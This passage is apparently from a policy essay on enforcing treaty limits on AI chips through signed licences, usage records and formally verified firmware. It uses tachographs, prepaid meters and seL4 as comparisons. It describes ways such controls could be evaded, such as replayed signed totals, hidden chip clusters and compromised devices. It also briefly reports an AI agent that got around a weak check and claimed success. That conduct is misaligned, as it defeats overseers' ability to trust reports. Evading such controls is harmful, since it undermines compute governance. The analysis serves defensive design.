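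The hacked vending system is the most important case for a treaty. A meter has no way to distinguish a correctly encrypted token ordered by the utility from one ordered by an intruder, and a chip would have the same problem with correctly signed licences. Keeping the signing key in secure hardware would not be enough if an intruder could get that hardware to sign licences. The authority should also compare the licences that chips report using with those it meant to issue, and give each licence an end date so that illegal ones eventually stop working.

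Other customers bypass the meter. Johannesburg's utility, City Power, extended a halt on converting accounts to prepaid meters after it found people receiving free electricity through unauthorised connections, and it planned to audit its customer database to find them, according to Mawson's *City Power halts meter rollout over free electricity loophole* (2026). For AI, the equivalent of an unauthorised connection is a hidden cluster of chips that have no guarantee processor. A more secure meter would not help in either case, because the use bypasses it.

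### Driving limits with many clauses

Tachographs apply more complicated rules than phones or meters. European law requires them in most lorries and coaches. They record speed, stops and driver activity, and *Regulation 561* (2006) sets the limits on driving time. A driver may drive nine hours a day, according to *EU rules for working in road transport*, and the regulation allows ten hours twice a week. It also limits driving to 56 hours in a week and 90 in any two consecutive weeks, and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving.

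These limits apply to drivers, who may use several lorries, so each driver has a personal card that stores the record. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a study of the regulation's mathematical oddities, describes this card. The card solves much the same problem as the log that Petrie and Aarne would attach to data moving between chips.

The weekly limits use calendar weeks, which begin on Monday, rather than rolling windows. Suppose a driver rests until Thursday and then drives 34 hours by Sunday. The next week, the driver takes Wednesday off and drives 56 hours, then drives 20 hours on the Monday and Tuesday of the third week. No two consecutive calendar weeks total more than 90 hours, but the driver has driven 110 hours in the 14 days starting on the first Thursday.

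Counting by calendar week also makes the rule ambiguous. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) uses Article 6.1 of the regulation, which allows the two ten-hour days, as its main example because lawmakers intended a tachograph to compute it. Article 6.1 does not specify which week a ten-hour shift belongs to if the driver works through midnight on Sunday. A programmer has to choose, so tachographs from two manufacturers might assign the same shift to different weeks.

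### One hour of slow traffic

*To drive or not to drive* (Fernández-Duque, Joosten and colleagues, 2021) shows that small changes in a driving record, even those caused by rounding, can decide whether the law treats the driving as legal. EU technical rules require a tachograph to label each minute with a single activity, the longest continuous one in that minute, except that a minute between two driving minutes also counts as driving.

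If a lorry spends an hour in a queue, repeatedly moving for 29 seconds and standing for 31, the label depends on where the clock minute begins.

| The lorry starts moving at | Each clock minute contains | Label | Driving recorded in the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds past the minute | 29 seconds driving, 31 standing | Other work | 0 minutes |
| 15 seconds past the minute | 15 seconds standing, 29 driving, 16 standing | Driving | 60 minutes |

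In the second row, the longest continuous activity is driving, because the minute boundary splits each stop in two. The lorry moves for 29 minutes in both cases. If the driver has already driven for 8 hours and 20 minutes that day, the true total is 8 hours and 49 minutes. The tachograph records either 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is legal, or 9 hours and 20 minutes, which is illegal unless the driver uses one of the week's two longer days.

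The exception for minutes between two driving minutes is also ambiguous. Suppose a lorry drives for a minute, stands for two and drives for another. If both middle minutes are labelled "standing", the exception does not apply, because each has only one driving neighbour. But if both are labelled "driving", each has two driving neighbours, so the exception justifies the label. Both records satisfy the wording. A programmer can avoid this circularity by assigning all the labels without the exception and then applying it once to those labels, but the rule has to specify that procedure.

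A chip can avoid these problems by counting its operations exactly instead of labelling whole minutes. But it would need labels if a treaty limited "training time" and the chip had to classify each minute as training or inference. Similarly, tachographs can detect that a lorry is standing still, but they depend on the driver to indicate whether the time is rest or work such as loading.

### Judging two months of minutes

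Inspectors cannot check long driving records by eye. Müller and Joosten (2023), in *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, calculate that two months of driving produce a record of 87,840 minutes, and say that only an algorithm can judge whether it is legal. Even transport experts cannot interpret the logs directly. The experts who supplied the data for *Discovering and Explaining Driver Behaviour under HoS Regulations* (2023) had records with thousands of activities per group of drivers and asked for software to summarise them.

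Müller and Joosten examine how far stopwatch automata can express the regulation. A stopwatch automaton is a simple machine with a fixed set of states and several stopwatches that it can pause and reset. The 45-minute break rule needs two stopwatches, one that runs while the driver is driving and one that times the current break. When the break reaches 45 minutes, the machine resets the driving stopwatch. If the driving stopwatch passes 270 minutes, the driver has broken the rule. A chip's policy language could use stopwatches in the same way for a rule such as "after 100 hours of training, pause for inspection".

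Weekly rest takes more work to check. A rest that spans two weeks may count towards either week, but not both. If every rest in a year spanned two weeks, a program that tried every combination would have to test 2⁵², or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. A better program goes through the year once and carries both possibilities forward from week to week. This is fast but harder for an inspector to follow than a comparison with a number.

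The choice of week also causes trouble for a device that has to decide immediately, because whether last weekend's rest was sufficient may depend on how the driver rests next weekend. A device deciding on Monday morning whether to stop the lorry would not yet have all the information that an inspector has when reading the record a month later.

### When a record is enough

A tachograph provides evidence for a later penalty. It doesn't stop the lorry when the driver reaches the limit, because stopping it on a motorway would be dangerous. Phones and meters block use because it would cost the seller too much to pursue each customer over a song or a few units of electricity.

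| | Phone | Prepayment meter | Tachograph | AI chip under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Customer | Household | Driver and haulage company | Company or state |
| Who gains by cheating | Customer | Household, or seller of illegal tokens | Driver or employer | The same company or state |
| What happens at the limit | The song stops | The power stops | The tachograph keeps recording | The treaty has to decide |
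| Who bears the loss | Publisher | Utility and paying customers | Other road users | Rival states, and perhaps everyone |

Recording usage has a large advantage over blocking it when rival states distrust each other's software. Each state can write its own version of the complicated program that checks the record, and run it outside the device on the same data. If the results differ, experts can look for the error and run the programs again. If a program blocks work instead, a bug will already have wrongly stopped the chips or let them run by the time anyone finds it. The device still has to keep an accurate record, but that takes much less code than checking the record against the rules.

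The disadvantages are delay and weak penalties. A court can fine a haulage company, but a state that breaks a treaty may refuse to accept any punishment, and by then the model has already been trained. Suppose inspectors read the chips' records every 30 days and a treaty body needs another 30 days to act. In that time, 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer already at a ceiling of 10²⁶ would overshoot it by about half, but the same amount of computation is 52 times the 10²⁴ ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

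Success with phones and meters is also weak evidence that blocking would work against a state. Those devices had to resist customers with little money and little to gain from each attack. Eskom lost 13.1 terawatt-hours to theft and still reported a profit of R30.3 billion. A treaty can tolerate much less evasion, because a state that hid 10,000 of its 100,000 chips could use them to pass 10²⁶ FLOP within months.

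The usage reports that Petrie suggests would combine blocking with recording. The chip would block work only when its balance ran out, and inspectors would check its report against the complicated rules before signing another licence. A rule as complicated as weekly rest could then apply to AI chips without the chip having to run the code that checks compliance.

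## How much code rival states could inspect

Usage reports would move the most complicated rules off the chip, but rival states would still have to inspect the code that stays on it. The published proposals differ on how much code that should be.

### A general-purpose processor or a fixed circuit

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* requires that nobody be able to bypass the check and that decision-makers have "maximum flexibility" to change the rules without changing the hardware. It therefore calls for a processor that can run general-purpose programs. Some of the rules it describes, such as a limit on total FLOP or a licence that expires, are among the five kinds of limit. It also describes treaty rules that might forbid a particular model design, cap the amount of training data, or require a standard safety test in every large training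 run. A chip could enforce these only by analysing the work itself.

Flexibility is valuable because chips take years to replace. Petrie and Aarne estimate that after a manufacturer starts work on a built-in feature, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips without that feature to become too old for frontier AI development. If the negotiators had left out a rule, they might have to wait that long to add it.

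Other designs are much narrower. RAND's offline licensing needs only a licence, a meter and a throttle. Petrie's security blocks reduce the rule to a balance and a signature check, both wired into the circuit. This wiring prevents anyone from loading a hidden program later, but it also makes a loophole in the rule impossible to repair.

Petrie and Aarne want a processor that runs general logic and that outsiders can still audit. Ideally it could recompute the work of one of the 192 main computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100, to check that the chip does what it reports. It would also store months of logs. They estimate that designing the processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that developing a language to describe AI workloads and a system to check them would take about 20 more. A budget needs hardly any of this, since the processor only has to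 subtract from a balance.

As a compromise, a general-purpose processor can run one fixed program that accepts rules only in a restricted language. Inspectors would read that program once, and the language would determine how much they had to read each time the rules changed.

### One budget at three levels

In the earlier example of a budget with an exempt medical simulation, the chip may do 10²¹ FLOP in March, about 12 days' work at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the signed simulation may do a further 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

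In the most restricted language, the authority picks a rule from a fixed menu and fills in the numbers:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Rule | 4 (budget with one exempt program) |
| Chip | Identity of the chip |
| Licence number | 17 |
| Start | 1 March, 00:00 |
| End | 1 April, 00:00 |
| Ordinary allowance | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Exempt program | Fingerprint of the simulation |
| Exempt allowance | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

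The inspector reads the code for rule 4 once, then checks eight values each month. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing such numbers within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than changing the whole system.

The code has to be correct for every value in that range. If a programmer stored the ordinary allowance in a 64-bit field that dropped the excess digits, 10²¹ would become about 3.9 × 10¹⁸, and the chip would stop after just over an hour. Tests with allowances small enough to fit in the field would not reveal the mistake.

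A richer language lets the authority write new rules from comparisons, additions, subtractions and stored balances, but has no loops. The licence sets the two balances once, and the rule is:

```
when a piece of work of size x would finish at time f:
  if now < 1 March or f > 1 April:     refuse
  else if program = P and x ≤ exempt:  exempt := exempt − x; allow
  else if x ≤ ordinary:                ordinary := ordinary − x; allow
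  else:                                refuse
```

Here the inspector reads the interpreter, the program that carries out such rules, and then every new ruleset. Without loops, each line runs at most once per decision, so the inspector knows the longest time a decision can take. The inspector can follow this rule by hand because it has only four outcomes. Twenty independent conditions could combine in over a million ways, so a program would have to check them.

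Such a program could check that every path ending in "allow" first confirms that some balance covers x and then subtracts x from it, and that no path adds to a balance. If both hold, the chip can never do more than 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP under this licence, whatever order the work arrives in. If the code failed to subtract x from the exempt balance, the simulation could run all month without using up its allowance, and the program would catch the error.

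Some rules are awkward to express without loops. To apply a 90-day window, the chip must add up 91 daily totals, so the language needs a built-in operation for that sum. The log that counts FLOP across many chips may have a million entries, which the circuit that handles the log would have to add up outside the language.

Amazon Web Services designed a language with similar aims for deciding who may do what in a computer application. *Cedar* (2024) explains that the language's designers limited what it can express so that software can analyse any set of policies exactly. An engineer can use this analysis to confirm that reorganising the policies has not changed the permissions. Rival states would want the same guarantee about a redrafted ruleset.

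Cedar, however, keeps no record of past requests. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes an evaluator that decides from the request and the data that the application provides. To enforce a budget, the application would have to supply the amount used so far. Cedar is therefore good evidence that people can build an analysable language for caps and exemptions, but weaker evidence that they can build one for budgets. Cedar also ignores any policy that produces an error, so an error in a prohibition would lift the ban. A treaty language should block the work instead.

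With arbitrary code, the March budget would still take about ten lines. But the inspector would have to read the whole program, and reread it after each update, because any other line might raise a balance or copy the owner's data. Rice's theorem, which Petrie and Aarne mention in connection with analysing AI workloads, rules out an automatic method that correctly determines, for every possible program, whether it does such things. People can still prove facts about one particular program.

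| | Fixed menu | Loop-free language | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next month's budget | New numbers | New numbers | New numbers, if the program reads them from a file |
| A new exemption with its own allowance | New numbers, if the menu includes it | New ruleset | New program |
| A 90-day window | New firmware, unless the menu includes it | New ruleset, if the language can sum daily totals | New program |
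| A ban on one model design | Not possible | Not possible without help from another program | Possible if the program can recognise the design |

All five kinds of limit fit in the first two columns. The dispute over general-purpose computation is therefore mostly about rules on what a chip computes, which would require inspecting far more code than any limit on how much it computes.

### What a short program can hide

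Code is harder to read than its length suggests. Petrie and Aarne print an 18-line function that decides whether a chip should accept new firmware. It goes through the signatures, skips any from unknown or repeated signers, and accepts the firmware once k authorised parties have signed it.

Each line does what it should, but the function would also accept an old version with a known flaw, because k parties once signed that version and the function doesn't compare version numbers. The function is only a sketch, and Petrie and Aarne list protection against old versions as a separate hardware requirement. An inspector who had only the 18 lines would have to notice that the version check is missing.

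The function also calls other code to compute the fingerprint and verify each signature. That code is much longer, and it is also part of the trusted code base.

### What it took to prove seL4

The seL4 project is the best measure of how much work it takes to prove a small program correct. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Klein (2009) reported the first formal proof that a complete general-purpose kernel always does what its specification describes.

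The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page from the research group that built the kernel, reports that the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. The whole project took about 25 person-years. The group found 160 bugs, 16 through testing and student projects and 144 while verifying the C code. A state that only tested a rival's chip could expect to miss many errors too.

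The effort needed to prove a program correct rises steeply with the size of its specification. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts seL4's proof of correctness at 11 person-years and cites research showing that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a program with a specification a tenth the size of seL4's would take a hundredth of the effort, or about six weeks for one person. A specification ten times the size would take 1,100 person-years. These figures are only illustrative, because every project requires some work regardless of size and the rule may not hold over such a wide range.

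Dividing a program into k separate modules could cut the effort to 1/k at best. Heiser notes that this doesn't help much with seL4, whose functions depend closely on each other. It should help more with a menu of rules, because in Schneider's theory monitors can run side by side, so inspectors could prove the code for each rule correct separately. Heiser also reports early signs that automated tools can verify components of fewer than 500 lines, and the code for a single rule could well be that short.

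A guarantee processor that runs arbitrary code would need an operating system to stop one program from changing another's balance, but one that offers only a menu of rules might not. seL4 is a natural candidate for that operating system, and Aarne and Petrie name it among the open projects that a guarantee processor could build on.

seL4's *Fact Sheet* counts 1.3 million lines of proof today and no violation of a proved property since 2009. That is an impressive record, but the proof has limits that matter for a treaty. It assumes that the hardware works correctly, it applies only to one processor core, and it does not rule out leaks through the timing of operations. It would not have found the hardware leak in Winbond's flash chips.

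The proof also doesn't yet cover the seL4 feature that most resembles a usage limit, which can restrict a program to, for example, 2 microseconds of processor time in every 10. The version of the kernel with this feature was unverified as of March 2026, and Heiser expected its proof in 2027.

### Proofs written by AI

People wrote most of seL4's proof by hand. As recently as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* used a theorem from seL4 to illustrate why language models struggled with proofs about real software.

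Progress since then has been fast. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude, in work with the proof specialist Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, more than a hundred times the length of seL4's (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). In November, *ProofCoder* (2026) raised the success rate on two sets of test problems from 47 to 60 per cent at about half the previous cost.

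According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian news site OpenNET, Claude's 180 million lines prove that the programs make no memory errors on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed. Having no memory errors is a weaker property than seL4's, because a meter with that property could still record every job as zero FLOP. For one program, the Linux kernel's code for the compression format zlib, Claude proved that the code follows the published standard, which is the kind of proof a treaty would need.

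Proofs that are easy to produce are especially useful between rivals, because a state doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. A separate program called a proof checker tests each step and rejects any that does not follow. A state could therefore accept a proof written by its rival's AI after running it through its own checker. Such proofs also make updates easier. *ProofCoder* notes that changing a program can invalidate its proof, and the firmware used under a treaty might change every three months.

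Proof checkers have bugs too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in the checker of Lean, a widely used proof system, and links to two reports on such flaws from August 2026. Lean now includes four additional checkers. Claude wrote one under close supervision and proved it consistent, and Lean's original checker confirmed the proof. A second version of Claude's checker, in another programming language, guards against faults in the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Rival states could each add a checker and accept only proofs that pass every checker.

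That arrangement favours short programs. De Moura says the current way of using independent checkers does not scale to the largest proofs, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. In OpenNET's example, a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. If that ratio held, a rule checker of 3,000 instructions would need about 100,000 lines. The new Lean checker checks a library of 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds.

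### Someone still has to read the specification

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a verification company, so they have a stake in this claim, but other evidence supports it.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. Some defects survived because nobody had specified the relevant property. One encoder worked for only one set of parameters, and a menu of rules could have the same problem. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. A state has more reason for caution than a mathematician, because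 its rival may leave out a property on purpose.

For an ordinary balance a and end date T, the specification is short. A genuine licence is in force, and a piece of work of size x would finish at time f:

the chip allows the work ⇔ f ≤ T and x ≤ a

After the work, the balance must be a − x. The symbol ⇔ means that each side implies the other, so the specification rules out both excess work and a hidden off-switch that makes the chip refuse permitted work.

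A signature check also has a short specification, though its code may be long. AI-written proofs should make larger programs of this kind acceptable to a distrustful state, since inspectors would need to read the specification but not every line of the code.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model on secure hardware could review the logs for disguised violations of a ban on a type of AI research. No formula defines a disguised violation, so no proof can show that the model identifies them correctly, and no inspector can read its billions of parameters. AI-written proofs are therefore least useful for rules like this ban, which have the greatest need for general-purpose computation.

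### From the proved code to the chip

Inspectors also have to confirm that the chip runs the program they examined, because the compiler could introduce errors or a backdoor. seL4's developers prove that the compiled code matches the C code. Others prove properties of the compiled code directly, as in the Anthropic project. Leip (2026) reports such a proof for a complete program on x86, the instruction set of most PCs, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Leip also notes that x86 is much harder to model than the open RISC-V instruction set. A new guarantee processor could use RISC-V to make proofs easier. Nvidia's AI chips reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small RISC-V control processors.

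A factory could still build a different circuit from the one in the published design. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and imaging some of them in detail. If a fraction p of the devices is tested and n of them are compromised, the chance of testing at least one compromised device is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/1,000, the chance of testing at least one compromised device is about 10 per cent if there are 100 of them, 63 per cent if there are 1,000 and over 99.99 per cent if there are 10,000. Sampling therefore suits FLOP limits well, because a state would need thousands of compromised chips to gain much computing power. It protects poorly against model theft, for which one compromised device may be enough. Even when a compromised chip is tested, the test might not recognise a subtle change.

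If states cannot agree on a single design, each of two blocs could supply its own guarantee processor. Every chip would carry both and would lock down if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think the cost might rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price, which they consider bearable. They add that everyone would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs.

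Simple rules suit this arrangement best because two independent programs that subtract whole numbers should always agree. Two programs that classify AI workloads would sometimes disagree about a legitimate job, which would lock the chip. Petrie and Aarne also consider using three processors that decide by majority, so that one faulty processor could not stop the chip.

### Records kept outside the chip

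Cedar's approach suggests another way to reduce how much code rivals must inspect. A chip could keep no history and decide each request from a total that someone else maintains. One objection is that rivals would then have to trust the record-keeper instead of the chip.

The March budget can test that reply. Suppose the owner wants to do another 10²⁰ FLOP, and the record-keeper sends a signed message that the chip has used 7 × 10²⁰ so far. The chip adds the two amounts and, because the sum is under 10²¹, allows the work. The next day, the owner presents the same message, and the chip allows another 10²⁰ FLOP.

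To prevent this, the chip needs a nonce for each request and a short-term balance, as in Petrie's design with random nonces.

Moving the total off the chip does not shorten the chip's code, because the chip must now check a signature for every request, and the circuit for that is far larger than an 87-bit counter. The chip no longer needs permanent memory for its past use, though, which is a gain because researchers have defeated that component in phones and PCs.

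The reply is right that the record-keeper becomes powerful. A dishonest record-keeper could let a chip exceed its budget by understating the chip's use, or stop the chip by refusing to answer. If the chip owner's government kept the only record, the budget would not restrain that government.

However, if the record were kept outside the chip, each state could store a copy of every licence and add up the totals itself. A million chips with one licence a week would produce 52 million entries a year, or about 10 gigabytes at 200 bytes each. If every licence needed signatures from several states, those states would have to collude to produce a false total. Each state could check its copy with arithmetic alone, whereas checking a counter inside a sealed chip would mean trusting the enclosure or breaking it open.

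The states would also learn how much work each chip was licensed to do, which some owners would consider sensitive. As with extensions to a ruleset, requiring more signatures makes cheating harder but gives more states the power to stop the chips.

Outside records help most with rolling-window limits. A chip that enforces a 90-day limit of B on its own needs a protected record of 91 daily totals. The authority can instead issue a separate licence for each day, with allowances that add up to at most B over any 91 consecutive days. Any 90-day stretch touches at most 91 calendar days, so the owner cannot exceed the limit. The chip then needs a clock and a balance but no long record.

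But an owner who left a chip idle on Monday would lose that day's allowance, so this version is stricter than the original rule for people whose work is irregular.

### The parts each rule needs

The table lists what inspectors would have to examine on the chip. A comparator is the circuit or code that tests whether one number is larger than another. A chip that accepts new rulesets must also store the version number of the newest ruleset, whatever kind of rule it enforces.

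| Rule | Comparator | Counter | Permanent memory for past use | Trusted clock | Signature check | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | Yes | Only over a brief interval | No | No | For new rulesets | No |
| Cap on cluster size | Yes | Number of chips | No | No | For new rulesets and the identity of other chips | Yes |
| Cumulative budget, through licences | Yes | Remaining balance | Last licence number, or none with random nonces | No | For every licence | Only for a total per model |
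| Rolling window, recorded on the chip | Yes | One total per day | All the daily totals | Yes | For new rulesets | No |
| Rolling window, through daily licences | Yes | Remaining balance | Last licence number | Yes | For every licence | No |
| Permission with an end date | Yes | No | No | Yes | For every permission | No |
| Exemption for a signed program | Yes | Its own balance, if limited | Only if it works once or has its own allowance | Only if it ends on a date | For every certificate | No |

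Every rule depends on the signature check, so a single flaw there could let an owner forge rulesets and any kind of licence. The check is therefore the part most worth proving correct first, and rival states could reuse the proof for all seven rules. The proof would not protect the signing keys, which are kept outside the chip.
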